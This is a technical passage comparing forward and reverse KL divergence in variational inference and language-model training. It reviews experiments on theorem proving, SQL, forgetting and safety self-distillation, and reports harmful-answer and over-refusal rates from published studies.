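Pictures with one or two variables make forward KL look like the cautious choice, since it at least includes everything. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, show that this impression is wrong when there are many variables. Their first test fitted independent Gaussians to a target in which every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.5, with up to 50 variables. For that target, the Gaussian formulas give these shares outside the region that holds 95% of the target:

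| Variables | Forward-KL fit | Reverse-KL fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 6% |
| 10 | 43% | 6% |
| 50 | 95% | 5% |

The forward-KL fit matches the distribution of each variable exactly, but its samples deviate slightly from many of the target's correlations. With 50 variables, these small errors add up, and nearly every sample falls where the target has almost no probability. The reverse-KL fit stays inside the region where the target is concentrated but covers it poorly. With 50 variables, over half of the target's probability lies outside the region that holds 95% of the fit's.

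Dhaka and colleagues used exact formulas to find the best fits, so errors in training did not affect the results. As the number of variables grew, k̂ rose quickly for forward KL and stayed fairly stable for reverse KL. Here overshooting does raise k̂, because so few samples land where the target has most of its probability that the ones that do have enormous ratios.

They then fitted both independent distributions and normalising flows, which use neural networks to bend a simple distribution into a complicated shape, to a regression with 2 to 50 coefficients and heavy-tailed noise. The forward-KL runs used 200 samples per step, compared with 10 for reverse KL, and started from the reverse-KL solution. Even so, at most step sizes, flows trained with forward KL converged only when the regression had two coefficients. Flows trained with reverse KL gave some of the best results.

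On each of six real data sets, reverse KL also predicted held-out data better than forward KL. For a survey data set with 11 parameters, the log-likelihood was −413 for reverse KL and −2,141 for forward KL, where higher is better. A slow but nearly exact method also got −413. With 90 parameters, the gap was smaller (−353 for reverse KL and −377 for forward KL), and both were far behind the nearly exact method's −234. Dhaka and colleagues recommend reverse KL except for easy problems with few variables. They did not test neural networks as targets, and they warn that the findings may not generalise.

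### How many samples reweighting needs

Forward KL fared badly in training partly because nobody could sample from the target. Dhaka and colleagues had to sample from the current fit and reweight, a technique called importance sampling. VAR and other forms of reweighted likelihood use it too, with the reference model π₀ as the source of samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it takes about

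n ≈ exp( KL(p‖π₀) )

samples to estimate averages under the target p reliably. The result holds when log( p/π₀ ) varies little around its average compared with the size of that average. With far fewer samples, the weights probably add up to too little, because the sample has missed the answers that hold most of the target's probability.

One of their examples reweights tosses of a fair coin to learn about 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formula gives a required sample size of roughly 3,700, while the usual calculation from the variance gives about 2.8 million. For 500 tosses, their formula gives more than 10¹⁷. Each toss adds only 0.08 nats of divergence, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the total.

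In alignment, the number of samples the formula requires depends heavily on the target. For the filtered target, KL(p₊‖π₀) is −log(1 − A0), where A0 is the reference model's harmful mass. Reweighting therefore needs about one sample for the dog prompt and 100 for the attacker's prompt, in line with the share of samples that a filter accepts. A graded reward with a small β can move the target much further from the reference model. At a KL of 20 nats, reweighting would need nearly 500 million samples per prompt. With only a few samples per prompt, a reweighted fit covers only the part of the target it sampled, so a mass-covering loss can still produce a narrow model.

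Later work has refined the result. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) also finds KL divergence a more accurate guide to sample size than variance. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for estimating the probability of a rare event. The estimate becomes reliable if and only if, for a typical draw from the target restricted to the event, the ratio of target to proposal becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. KL can overstate the number of samples needed, because a few draws with extreme ratios raise the average without changing the ratio for a typical draw.

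### Do these results carry over to language models?

The Gaussian examples depend on points lying between other points. Texts are discrete, and there is no halfway point between a complaint to the council and a talk with the neighbour. Overshooting can still occur by recombination, as in the drug example, where each half of the bad advice comes from a good answer. A language model is much less prone to this than an independent fit, because it conditions each token on the earlier ones and can easily learn which dose goes with which drug. The bigram model described earlier couldn't do the equivalent, and fitting it with forward KL left most of the leakage in place.

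Text length may have an effect similar to that of dimension for Gaussians. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that if implausible tokens together have a 3% chance at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain one, and the model then has to continue from it. Such errors accumulate much like the broken correlations above, although the 3% is illustrative, not measured, and an implausible word is rarely a dangerous one.

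Minka notes that every divergence gives similar results when the family fits the target well, so the analogy is weaker still for flexible families. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree with Dymetman about whether large language models fit their targets that well. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tested a clear mismatch by training models of 77 million to 800 million parameters to imitate one with about 3 billion. On news summaries, moving from forward KL to reverse KL reduced diversity and, when they sampled at full randomness, often improved quality. The differences in quality shrank at lower sampling temperatures, and the best divergence varied by task. These results agree with the textbook pattern, but they computed each divergence token by token on text written by the smaller model, which differs from fitting whole answers.

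Only some methods share the training difficulties that Dhaka and colleagues found. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples the filtered target directly, so it needs no importance weights. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) shows that, within a broad class of divergences, forward KL is the only one that allows training from target samples alone, without knowing their probabilities under the target. The post also reports early experiments in which reinforcement learning collapsed to one mode of its target, even when that target was an ordinary pre-training distribution. For language models, forward KL may therefore be easier to train with than reverse KL, the opposite of what Dhaka and colleagues found.

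Alignment also starts from a reference model that covers the target. Beh and colleagues prove an inequality that gives 1 − h ≥ exp( −KL(p₊‖π) ) for the filtered target, the same limit on leakage as before. At the start of training, the divergence is −log(1 − A0), so any policy with a lower forward KL on that prompt has less harmful mass than the reference model. On the dog prompt, a fit that lowers the divergence cannot end with more than 10% harmful mass, even if the model family suits the target badly.

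Suppose the reference model in Minka's example is independent and a filter keeps only the equal pairs. To produce the target's shares of 1/4 and 3/4, the reference model must put 46.4% of its probability on unequal pairs. The forward-KL fit lowers this to 37.5%, so the remaining harm was left over from the reference model rather than created by training. The limit helps only on prompts where training lowers the divergence, and on the attacker's prompt it only keeps h below 99%.

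Finally, harmful answers often form a separate peak instead of a thin tail. The poisoning advice is fluent and coherent, and it is the most likely kind of reply to the attacker's prompt. A flexible forward-KL fit keeps such a peak only if the target distribution has one, for instance because the reward is faulty. A reverse-KL fit may drop the peak if it is small, but may concentrate on it if it is large or if training starts nearby.

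This distinction also limits truncated sampling, a common remedy for unreliable tails that discards unlikely tokens when the model generates text. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, say that forward-KL training overestimates the long tail of its target, and they compare truncated sampling to a reverse-KL correction. One version, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%. Suppose answers B and C on the dog prompt both begin with "Get" and differ at the next token. In the reference model, the token that leads to the poison has a 25% probability, so truncation keeps it. In the tilted target at β = 0.5, its probability is only 4.3%, so truncation removes the poisoning advice. If a single token separates harmful from harmless replies on the attacker's prompt, the same rule applied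 to the reference model removes the harmless 1% and keeps the harmful replies.

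## Experiments that measure diversity and wrong answers

Tasks whose answers a computer program can check, such as mathematical proofs and database queries, give the cleanest comparison of the two directions of KL in real language models. Wrong answers stand in for harmful ones, and researchers can count them. Because the checker hardly ever accepts a wrong answer, the reward has few errors and the filtered target contains no wrong answers. This rules out two of the four explanations for leftover harm. If a model still gives wrong answers after training toward that target, either it cannot match the target or the training fell short, for instance because it used too few samples.

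### A theorem prover trained with a range of divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can verify every step. They started with 10,000 problems known to be solvable and set aside 200 for testing. They used the same filtered target in every run of their method and changed only the divergence, from forward KL at α = 0 to almost reverse KL at α = 0.999.

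The method samples proofs from the policy and gives each one the score

( p₊(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1,

where p₊ is the filtered target. It then applies a policy gradient, using the average score of the other proofs of the same problem as a baseline. A wrong proof has p₊ = 0, so it scores −1 at every α. Now take a correct proof that the policy gives ten times as often as the target does. At α = 0 it scores −0.9, almost as low as a wrong proof. At α = 0.999 it scores −0.002, because the tiny exponent brings nearly every ratio close to one. At the forward end, much of the training signal therefore goes into correcting the mix of correct proofs. The near-reverse end is almost the same as plain reward maximisation.

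The table gives the results for 256 sampled proofs per problem. Premise entropy measures how much a model varies the lemmas it uses in its proofs. The last two columns are calculated from the pass rates.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Premise entropy | Problems with no correct proof | Wrong proofs on the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 | 27 | 36% |
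| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 | 38 | 14% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 | 26 | 30% |
| Forward KL (α = 0) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 | 24 | 30% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 | 28 | 22% |
| Nearly reverse KL (α = 0.999) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 | 37 | 12% |

The probability of a wrong proof is one minus pass@1. It was 45% before training, 38% after training at the forward end and 28% after training at the near-reverse end. The forward end also kept more variety and solved more problems in 256 attempts. This is the textbook pattern, and the model, data and target were the same throughout.

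Near-reverse training made wrong proofs rare on most problems, but it increased the number of problems on which every sampled proof was wrong from 27 to 37. It solved 6 problems that the base model had not solved and lost 16 that the base model had. Forward training gained 7 and lost 4. Of the 45 problems that the base model solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, 24 reached a success rate of at least 20% after near-reverse training, while 14 were no longer solved at all. The 37 problems with only wrong proofs account for 18.5 of the 28.3 percentage points of wrong-answer probability. If wrong proofs were harmful answers, near-reverse training would have the lower average rate of harm but more prompts on which every sampled answer was harmful.

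The target does not explain the remaining errors. GRPO with β = 0.1 trains toward a tilted target. For a problem that the base model solves half the time, about one in 22,000 proofs drawn from that target is wrong. The trained model still gave wrong proofs 30% of the time on the problems it could solve. Its results almost match those of the forward-KL fit, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as changing the divergence.

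It remains unclear whether a limited model or the training path caused the differences between divergences. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by starting with a low α and raising it gradually during training. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at a high α from the start, the training path would matter. They left this experiment for future work.

The forward end of their α range also only approximates forward KL. Training was unstable for α of 0.5 or less unless they capped the scores at 10. At α = 0, the cap affects correct proofs that the policy generates less than one eleventh as often as the target, which are the proofs that forward KL weights most heavily. The results are also noisy, since one test problem changes pass@256 by half a point. At α = 0.96, the model had a pass@1 of 69.7% and a pass@256 of 86.0%, close to GRPO's accuracy with nearly all of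 the base model's coverage. But at α = 0.95 and 0.97, pass@256 was only 84.5% and 81.5%, so the good result may be due to chance. All the evidence comes from one base model and one task.

### Wrong proofs as a substitute for harmful answers

Kruszewski and colleagues note that following a checker less strictly carries little risk in theorem proving but could be more worrying when developers align a model's behaviour. The 38% figure doesn't measure that risk, because wrong proofs differ from harmful answers in several ways.

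A model usually gives a wrong proof because it can't find a correct one, but any competent model can give a harmless answer to the dog prompt, such as suggesting a talk with the neighbour. Training may therefore remove harmful advice much more easily than wrong proofs. However, an attacker may write a prompt that steers a capable model away from the harmless answers it knows, whereas on problems a model never solves, it has no correct proofs to be steered away from.

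The most worrying harmful outputs are also much rarer than wrong proofs. The experiment covers a fall in wrong proofs from 45% to 28%, and earlier calculations suggested that each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long. With 256 samples per problem, an error that occurs once in a thousand proofs would be missed about 77% of the time. Kruszewski and colleagues also used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99, so some of the rarest outputs could never appear. Their results show which divergence leaves more errors when errors are common, but the ranking could differ for errors that occur once in a million answers.

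### Penalties that cover the reference model

The theory predicted that a forward-KL penalty would leave more unwanted answers than a reverse-KL penalty when β is small, because forward KL heavily penalizes making any of the reference model's answers very rare. Experiments have mostly tested forward KL's effect on coverage, and their results conflict.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each problem from the original model. If at least six were correct, they treated the problem as mastered and stored a correct answer. During training, the forward-KL penalty raised the probability of these stored answers. The other problems had a reward and no penalty. The researchers compare the penalty to rehearsal, in which a learner keeps practising old material.

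They tested the models on Bird, the dataset used for training, and also on Spider, a different set of SQL questions, and mathematics, which the training did not include. "Greedy" means a single answer made by always choosing the most likely token. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. The last row uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric mixture of the two directions of KL.

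| Training on SQL | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward-KL penalty | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS penalty on all problems | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% | not reported |

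The forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties performed almost equally on Bird, but the forward-KL penalty was clearly better on Spider. It also preserved all of the model's mathematical ability, while the reverse-KL penalty left the model worse at mathematics than using no penalty. When Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the forward-KL penalty again gave better average coverage than the reverse-KL penalty, by 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4.8 points for the Llama model.

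In these results, coverage increased without reducing greedy accuracy. But greedy accuracy measures only one answer per problem, so it doesn't show how much probability a model gives to wrong answers. Besides its direction, the forward-KL penalty had the advantage that its stored answers were all correct. This made it similar to CoKL, described earlier, which applies forward KL only to the mix of correct answers, so it didn't push the model to preserve the original model's mistakes. When Li and colleagues extended the JS penalty and the reward to all problems, coverage on Bird rose above the original model's, but greedy accuracy fell below GRPO's. This looks more like the trade-off in the Lean experiment.

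*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, mentioned earlier, compares the two penalties and reports the opposite ranking for coverage. The reverse-KL penalty had the higher pass@16 on five of six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500, where it scored 84.8% against 75.6% for forward KL. On the sixth, a set of competition problems called AIME25, it scored 11.8% against 18.9%. The ranking depended partly on implementation details. After the researchers subtracted a rough baseline from the penalties, the reverse-KL score on MATH500 dropped to 68.3%, while the forward-KL score barely changed, at 75.2%.

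The source of the samples may explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues took their stored answers from the original model, so the training data still included correct answers that the policy might otherwise have stopped giving. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* estimates both penalties from the policy's own samples. Once the policy stops producing an answer, it no longer appears in those samples, and even a forward-KL penalty can't bring it back in practice. The measures also differ. In the *Future-KL* experiments, GRPO without any penalty raised pass@16 above the base model's on every benchmark, so these tests may reflect how reliably a model solves problems more than how many different solutions it keeps.

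### Matching rewards within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, tried to bring a forward-KL fit into ordinary reinforcement learning. Nobody can sample from the full target, so their method, DMPO (Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization), builds a small target for each group of eight sampled answers. It compares two distributions over the group:

- target share of answer i ∝ exp( r(i)/τ )
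- policy share of answer i ∝ exp( average log-probability per token of answer i ),

where τ is a temperature. The ideal loss would be the forward KL between them, but its gradient can become very large, so DMPO uses the squared difference and adds it to the GRPO loss.

The main test used ten kinds of optimisation problem that have many valid solutions of different quality, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model gave valid solutions 55.7% of the time when trained with GRPO and 61.9% when trained with DMPO, which includes a term meant to increase coverage. The quality ratio, which compares each solution with that of a standard algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero, was 38.4% for GRPO and 43.1% for DMPO. With 16 samples per problem, the ratio was 51.9% for GRPO and 58.3% for DMPO, which suggests that extra samples from the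 DMPO model included more good alternatives.

However, these results are weak evidence about forward KL. The matching term without GRPO gave a quality ratio of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone, so the gain depended on combining the two. The DMPO model also had lower entropy than the GRPO model during training. Li, Li and colleagues interpret this as structured diversity, in which the model varies its strategies but chooses words less randomly.

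The formula for the matching term may be another reason for the low entropy. In the main experiments τ was 1/15, so an answer with a reward 0.1 higher gets 4.5 times the target share. To match this, the policy's average log-probability per token must be 1.5 nats higher for the better answer. Over 400 tokens the difference is 600 nats, whereas a tilted target at the same temperature would require only 1.5 nats for the whole answer. The matching term does favour treating answers with equal rewards equally, but when rewards differ it requires a far stronger preference for the better answer than the target it was meant to approximate.

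### Long training runs

In the Lean experiment, training close to reverse KL reduced wrong answers but also reduced diversity. In longer runs, the loss of diversity may eventually make wrong answers more common again. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The reward on training problems kept rising, but accuracy on a separate set of competition problems peaked and then fell.

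They made the best version of the model the new reference model and continued training from it with reverse-KL penalties of different strengths (β). At β of 0.1 or less, accuracy still fell, but later. At β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. A version of the penalty with the correct gradient gave the same results, so the faulty gradient in GRPO's usual formula was not the cause.

Huang and colleagues also measured the KL between the policy and the reference model in both directions after 100 steps. A stronger penalty greatly reduced the reverse KL but reduced the forward KL much less. They conclude that the policy was dropping answers that the reference model gives. The measurement alone can't show whether those answers were good, since forward KL also rises when a policy stops making the reference model's mistakes. The fall in accuracy suggests that at least some of the dropped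 answers were useful.

Their remedy adds one correct answer from the reference model to each group of training samples, which kept training stable. Including incorrect answers from the reference model made training less stable. A second change, which optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference model, raised average accuracy on three competitions from 40.6% to 45.8% and pass@16 from 60.5% to 62.3%. The model therefore gave fewer wrong answers and lost less coverage, although Huang and colleagues chose which version of the model to report by its score on one of the three competitions. As with the SQL model, covering the reference model's good answers helped, and covering its bad ones was unnecessary.

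*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* describes similar failures in the Qwen and Phi model families. It groups answers into strategies, which are sets of answers whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together in a training update. In practice, these sets roughly match different methods of solving a problem. Accuracy eventually dropped suddenly under GRPO, two related methods, and GRPO with a KL or JS penalty. According to the paper, this happens because training keeps concentrating probability on one strategy per problem until too few strategies are left to solve a varied set of problems.

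The paper also proves that a fixed KL or JS penalty can't prevent this concentration if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by a large enough multiple of β. This agrees with the earlier example of two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, where the tilted target at β = 0.001 gives the weaker answer almost no probability. A forward-KL penalty of the same strength softens the concentration but doesn't prevent it, leaving the weaker answer with about 0.5% of the probability. The model would have about a 72% chance of giving that answer at least once in 256 attempts, but would seldom give it in ordinary use.

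The remedy was to train the policy on several strategies for each problem, not to change the divergence. A second language model suggested the strategies, and an extra loss term kept the policy from settling on just one. Training remained stable, and accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with the other training methods. The theorem doesn't apply when the best strategies have equal rewards, and the training runs measured only accuracy on reasoning tasks. Still, both results give reason to doubt that a mode-seeking method must keep reducing unwanted answers for as long as it runs.

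### Forgetting

Researchers noticed the loss of diversity before checkable rewards became common. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, but it also made the model perform better on unfamiliar kinds of input.

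Later work found a similar contrast for older skills. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning kept more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on a new task. This contradicts the expectation that supervised fine-tuning should forget less because it is mass-covering and reinforcement learning is mode-seeking. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), and traced it to training on the model's own answers.

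The choice of target helps explain these results. A forward-KL fit covers whatever is in its training data, which in supervised fine-tuning is usually text the model didn't generate. Suppose a lawyer writes all the demonstrations for the dog prompt, and each one recommends formal mediation, which the reference model suggests once in a thousand replies. A perfect fit would never recommend poison, but its KL divergence from the reference model, KL(p‖π₀), would be 6.9 nats. The filtered target keeps the model's own advice about the neighbour and the council, and its divergence is only 0.11 nats. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that no other distribution that always passes the filter has a smaller divergence from the reference model.

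Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward starts from the model's own acceptable answers, so it tends to stay nearer to them, even if it later loses some of their variety. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also trains on the model's own acceptable answers, but it is a forward-KL fit. The source of the training answers may therefore matter more for forgetting than the direction of KL.

Training on the model's own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting. In the SQL experiment, GRPO lowered the mathematics score by 8 points, and the reverse-KL penalty lowered it by 12. The experiment didn't include supervised fine-tuning for comparison, which might have lowered the score more. Rehearsing stored answers from the original model prevented the loss on average, although all those answers were to SQL problems.

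Forgetting can also affect safety, because a model learns during earlier training to refuse dangerous requests. Training it on SQL queries could change how it responds to harmful prompts, even if the training data contains none. Neither pass@k nor the share of wrong queries would reveal this change.

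## Experiments that measure harmful outputs

Safety experiments give a model dangerous or abusive prompts and score its responses, usually with a second model as the judge. They give more direct evidence about the harmful outputs that remain after training than experiments on mathematics or SQL do, but their results are harder to interpret. The judge makes mistakes, and most studies compare complete training methods, so the direction of KL changes along with the data, the starting model or the source of the training answers.

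### Reweighted likelihood and GRPO

Du and colleagues compared VAR, the forward-KL method that weights training answers by their exponentiated rewards, with a policy gradient. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on OffsetBias, a set of 8,500 preference examples, and tested them on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness collected by Anthropic. The harmlessness prompts come from people who were trying to provoke harmful replies. A reward model scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

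| Model and training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 61.75 | 70.38 | 2 h 54 min |
| Qwen2.5-3B, VAR | 63.30 | 68.56 | 42 min |
| Llama3.2-3B, supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 56.34 | 61.67 | 3 h 8 min |
| Llama3.2-3B, VAR | 57.97 | 62.69 | 37 min |

VAR had the higher harmlessness score on both models, by about 1.6 points. If mass-covering training preserved harm, VAR should have scored lower. It also trained four to five times faster.

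However, VAR and GRPO differ in more than their divergence. GRPO generated its own answers during training, while VAR learned from stored ones. On Llama, GRPO also needed supervised fine-tuning first to train stably. In a separate test, VAR and DPO each scored 64.00 on harmlessness after supervised fine-tuning of the same model. GRPO's 56.34 is far below both, so that GRPO run may simply have gone badly.

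The scores are also a poor measure of rare harm. The reward model that scored the test answers had supplied the rewards in training, so a harmful answer that it wrongly rated highly would raise the score. And because the score is an average, rare dangerous replies barely change it. If ordinary replies score 63 and dangerous ones score 0, a model that gives one dangerous reply in a thousand would lose only 0.06 points, about as much as the error of 0.05 that Du and colleagues report for the Qwen model's overall average.

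The sampling settings also hid part of the tail. Du and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even likelier. They also limited each choice to the 50 most likely tokens (top-k) and applied top-p sampling with a threshold of 90%. Suppose a reply can continue with either one harmless token or one harmful one. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, these settings remove the harmful token whenever its original probability is below about 15%. A model could therefore put substantial probability on the harmful token without the test ever sampling it.

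### Several divergences, one target

In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) fixed a target distribution for each of thirteen tasks and varied the loss used to fit it, comparing forward KL, reverse KL, JS divergence and total variation. Each method actually minimizes its divergence from the target, and learns from the policy's own samples. Most tests used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

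Two of the study's tasks concern social bias, the closest it comes to harm. In one, a classifier scored how much regard the model's text showed for a religious group. The average was 0.385 for prompts about Muslims and 0.568 for prompts about Christians. The target tilted the original model just enough to raise the average for Muslims to the average for Christians. Averaged over the divergences, training raised the ratio of the Muslim score to the Christian score from 0.68 to 0.80, closing well under half of the gap.

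In the other task, the biographies had to mention science, and half of them had to have more female than male pronouns. Reverse KL came closest to meeting these requirements but had lower entropy, the study's measure of diversity. Forward KL did worst of the four. Both tasks measure averages over many texts, so neither shows how often a model writes something abusive.

Across the tasks, reverse KL met the requirements best and produced the least varied text, while forward KL met them worst and produced the most varied text. The contrast persisted in a sentiment task as the models grew to 1.5 billion parameters. This fits the textbook pattern, but part of forward KL's weakness came from training. When the target required a particular word, the policy trained on forward KL ended up with a higher forward KL than policies trained on the other divergences, so a better fit by that measure was possible.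 Go and colleagues suspect that noise hampered the training, because the forward-KL score for a sample is p(y)/π(y), which is enormous for a few samples and small for the rest.

They also ran a test in which the model could match its target exactly. Forward KL still lagged. Reverse KL lost entropy early on, then recovered and covered the rest of the target. Dymetman's tiny model, described earlier, stayed collapsed in a similar situation, so being able to represent the target makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it.

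*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to other penalties for leaving the reference model. Its experiment looks similar, but changing the penalty changes the target. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic conversations and measured how often it ranked the preferred answer in a test pair above the rejected one. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 answers to each prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much those answers overlap, and the last column gives the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

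| Penalty | Preference accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

With the forward-KL penalty, the model's answers were more varied, but it ranked preference pairs only slightly better than chance. Some of that variety may be because it had learned little from the preferences. The study did not count harmful answers, and many of the pairs concern helpfulness.

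The formulas predict a difference in harm. DPO infers an answer's reward from how training changes its probability from π₀ to π. Up to a constant, the inferred reward is β · log(π/π₀) under the reverse-KL penalty and −β · π₀/π under the forward-KL penalty. Suppose people prefer A, a talk with the neighbour, to C, the poisoning advice, in 90% of comparisons. To reproduce that preference, the rewards must differ by log 9, or 2.2. If β is 0.1 and A's probability stays the same, the reverse-KL version has to make C about 3.5 billion times less likely. The forward-KL version has to make it only 23 times less likely, which leaves C at about 0.4% on the dog prompt.

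The direction of KL may also affect how a model handles mistakes in its training signal. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained strong models on the predictions of weaker ones in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They argue that forward KL makes the strong model copy the weak model's errors, while reverse KL concentrates on the weak model's confident predictions. In most of their settings, reverse KL produced the better strong model, and it was more robust to noisy labels. One of their theorems guarantees an improvement over the weak model when training adjusts only the last layer of a sufficiently pretrained model. That restriction matters because a model flexible enough to match a faulty target would reproduce its errors under either direction.

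Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, show that common alignment methods estimate the divergence between safe and harmful distributions, and they propose a KL-based method called KLDO. A larger divergence between those distributions means a clearer separation of safe from harmful, whereas fitting a policy to a target means reducing the policy's divergence from the target toward zero. KLDO's results are therefore not evidence about whether forward or reverse fits leave more probability on harmful outputs. The paper also finds that examples of compliance and refusal improve safety more than ordinary preference data does.

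### Learning to refuse from a safer copy

In 2026, several groups used self-distillation to train models to refuse harmful requests. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and receives extra instructions that make it safer. The student sees only the user's prompt and learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. Since the teacher's probabilities are known, researchers can switch the direction of the KL divergence without changing anything else.

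*SafeSteer* (2026) uses reverse KL on the grounds that a mode-seeking loss suits a model that should converge on one explicit refusal. The usual objection to mode-seeking is that it reduces variety, which matters little in a refusal. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this choice of loss on Qwen3-0.6B, keeping the teacher instructions, data and training schedule the same. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful answers on three sets of harmful prompts. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused, averaged over two other sets.

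| Loss | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Average harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.08 | 14.48 | 19.93 | 11.83 | 10.25 |
| Reverse KL | 2.83 | 15.23 | 22.58 | 13.55 | 8.49 |
| Equal mixture | 4.42 | 18.96 | 22.88 | 15.42 | 6.41 |

Forward KL resulted in the least harm on all three sets, the opposite of the usual prediction. Fu and colleagues explain that a student that has to cover the teacher's behaviour must learn its refusals, which displace harmful answers. The student trained with forward KL also refuses more harmless requests.

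Under the single-step formulas derived by Tajwar and colleagues and given earlier, forward KL also reduces harm faster when harm is common. Suppose the student complies with a harmful request 99% of the time and the teacher refuses it 95% of the time. A forward-KL step raises the logit for refusing by 0.94η, but a reverse-KL step raises it by only 0.07η because reverse KL weights each change by the student's current probability. Reverse KL reduces harm faster when harm is rare. If the student complies 1% of the time and the teacher 0.01% of the time, a reverse-KL step lowers the logit for complying by 0.046η and a forward-KL step lowers it by 0.010η. A result at harm rates of 12% to 15% may therefore not hold for harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies.

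The ranking itself may also be unreliable. An equal mixture of the two losses should land between them, but it had the most harm and the least over-refusal, which suggests chance played a part. Each row comes from one training run, and the researchers chose which checkpoint to report by its score on the same five test sets. They describe the decoding as greedy in one place and as truncated sampling in another, and either would hide rare answers.

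Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. Their teacher receives a harmful question in English, where the model's safeguards are strong, and the student receives the same question in another language. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over ten languages.

| Model | Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
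| Qwen-3-8B | MultiJail | 12.79 | 10.04 |
| Qwen-3-8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.53 | 7.62 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MultiJail | 2.67 | 2.03 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.84 | 1.78 |

Reverse KL did better in all four comparisons, though some of the gaps are small. Qin and colleagues found that using another language model as the judge sometimes changed the ranking of two versions of their method that scored about a point apart. After reverse-KL training, 68% of MultiJail attacks in Swahili still succeeded against Qwen-3-8B, and these account for two thirds of the reverse-KL average in the first row.

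Together, the two studies don't establish which direction of KL leaves less harm. They differ in model size, teacher and languages. Qin and colleagues also put extra weight on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which might make up for reverse KL's weak signal when the student rarely refuses. Neither study measured how varied the students' harmless answers were, and both computed KL token by token on the student's own text instead of fitting whole answers.

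The choice of teacher had a far larger effect. Fu and colleagues compared safety instructions for Qwen3-0.6B's teacher in a smaller experiment with 96 harmful training prompts. The weakest instruction turned an unsafe answer into a safe one on 11% of test prompts, and the student gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench prompts. The strongest instruction did this on 78% of test prompts, and the student gave harmful answers to 5% of HarmBench prompts. Most of the harm left by the weakest instruction was therefore already in the teacher, which is the target the student is trained to match.

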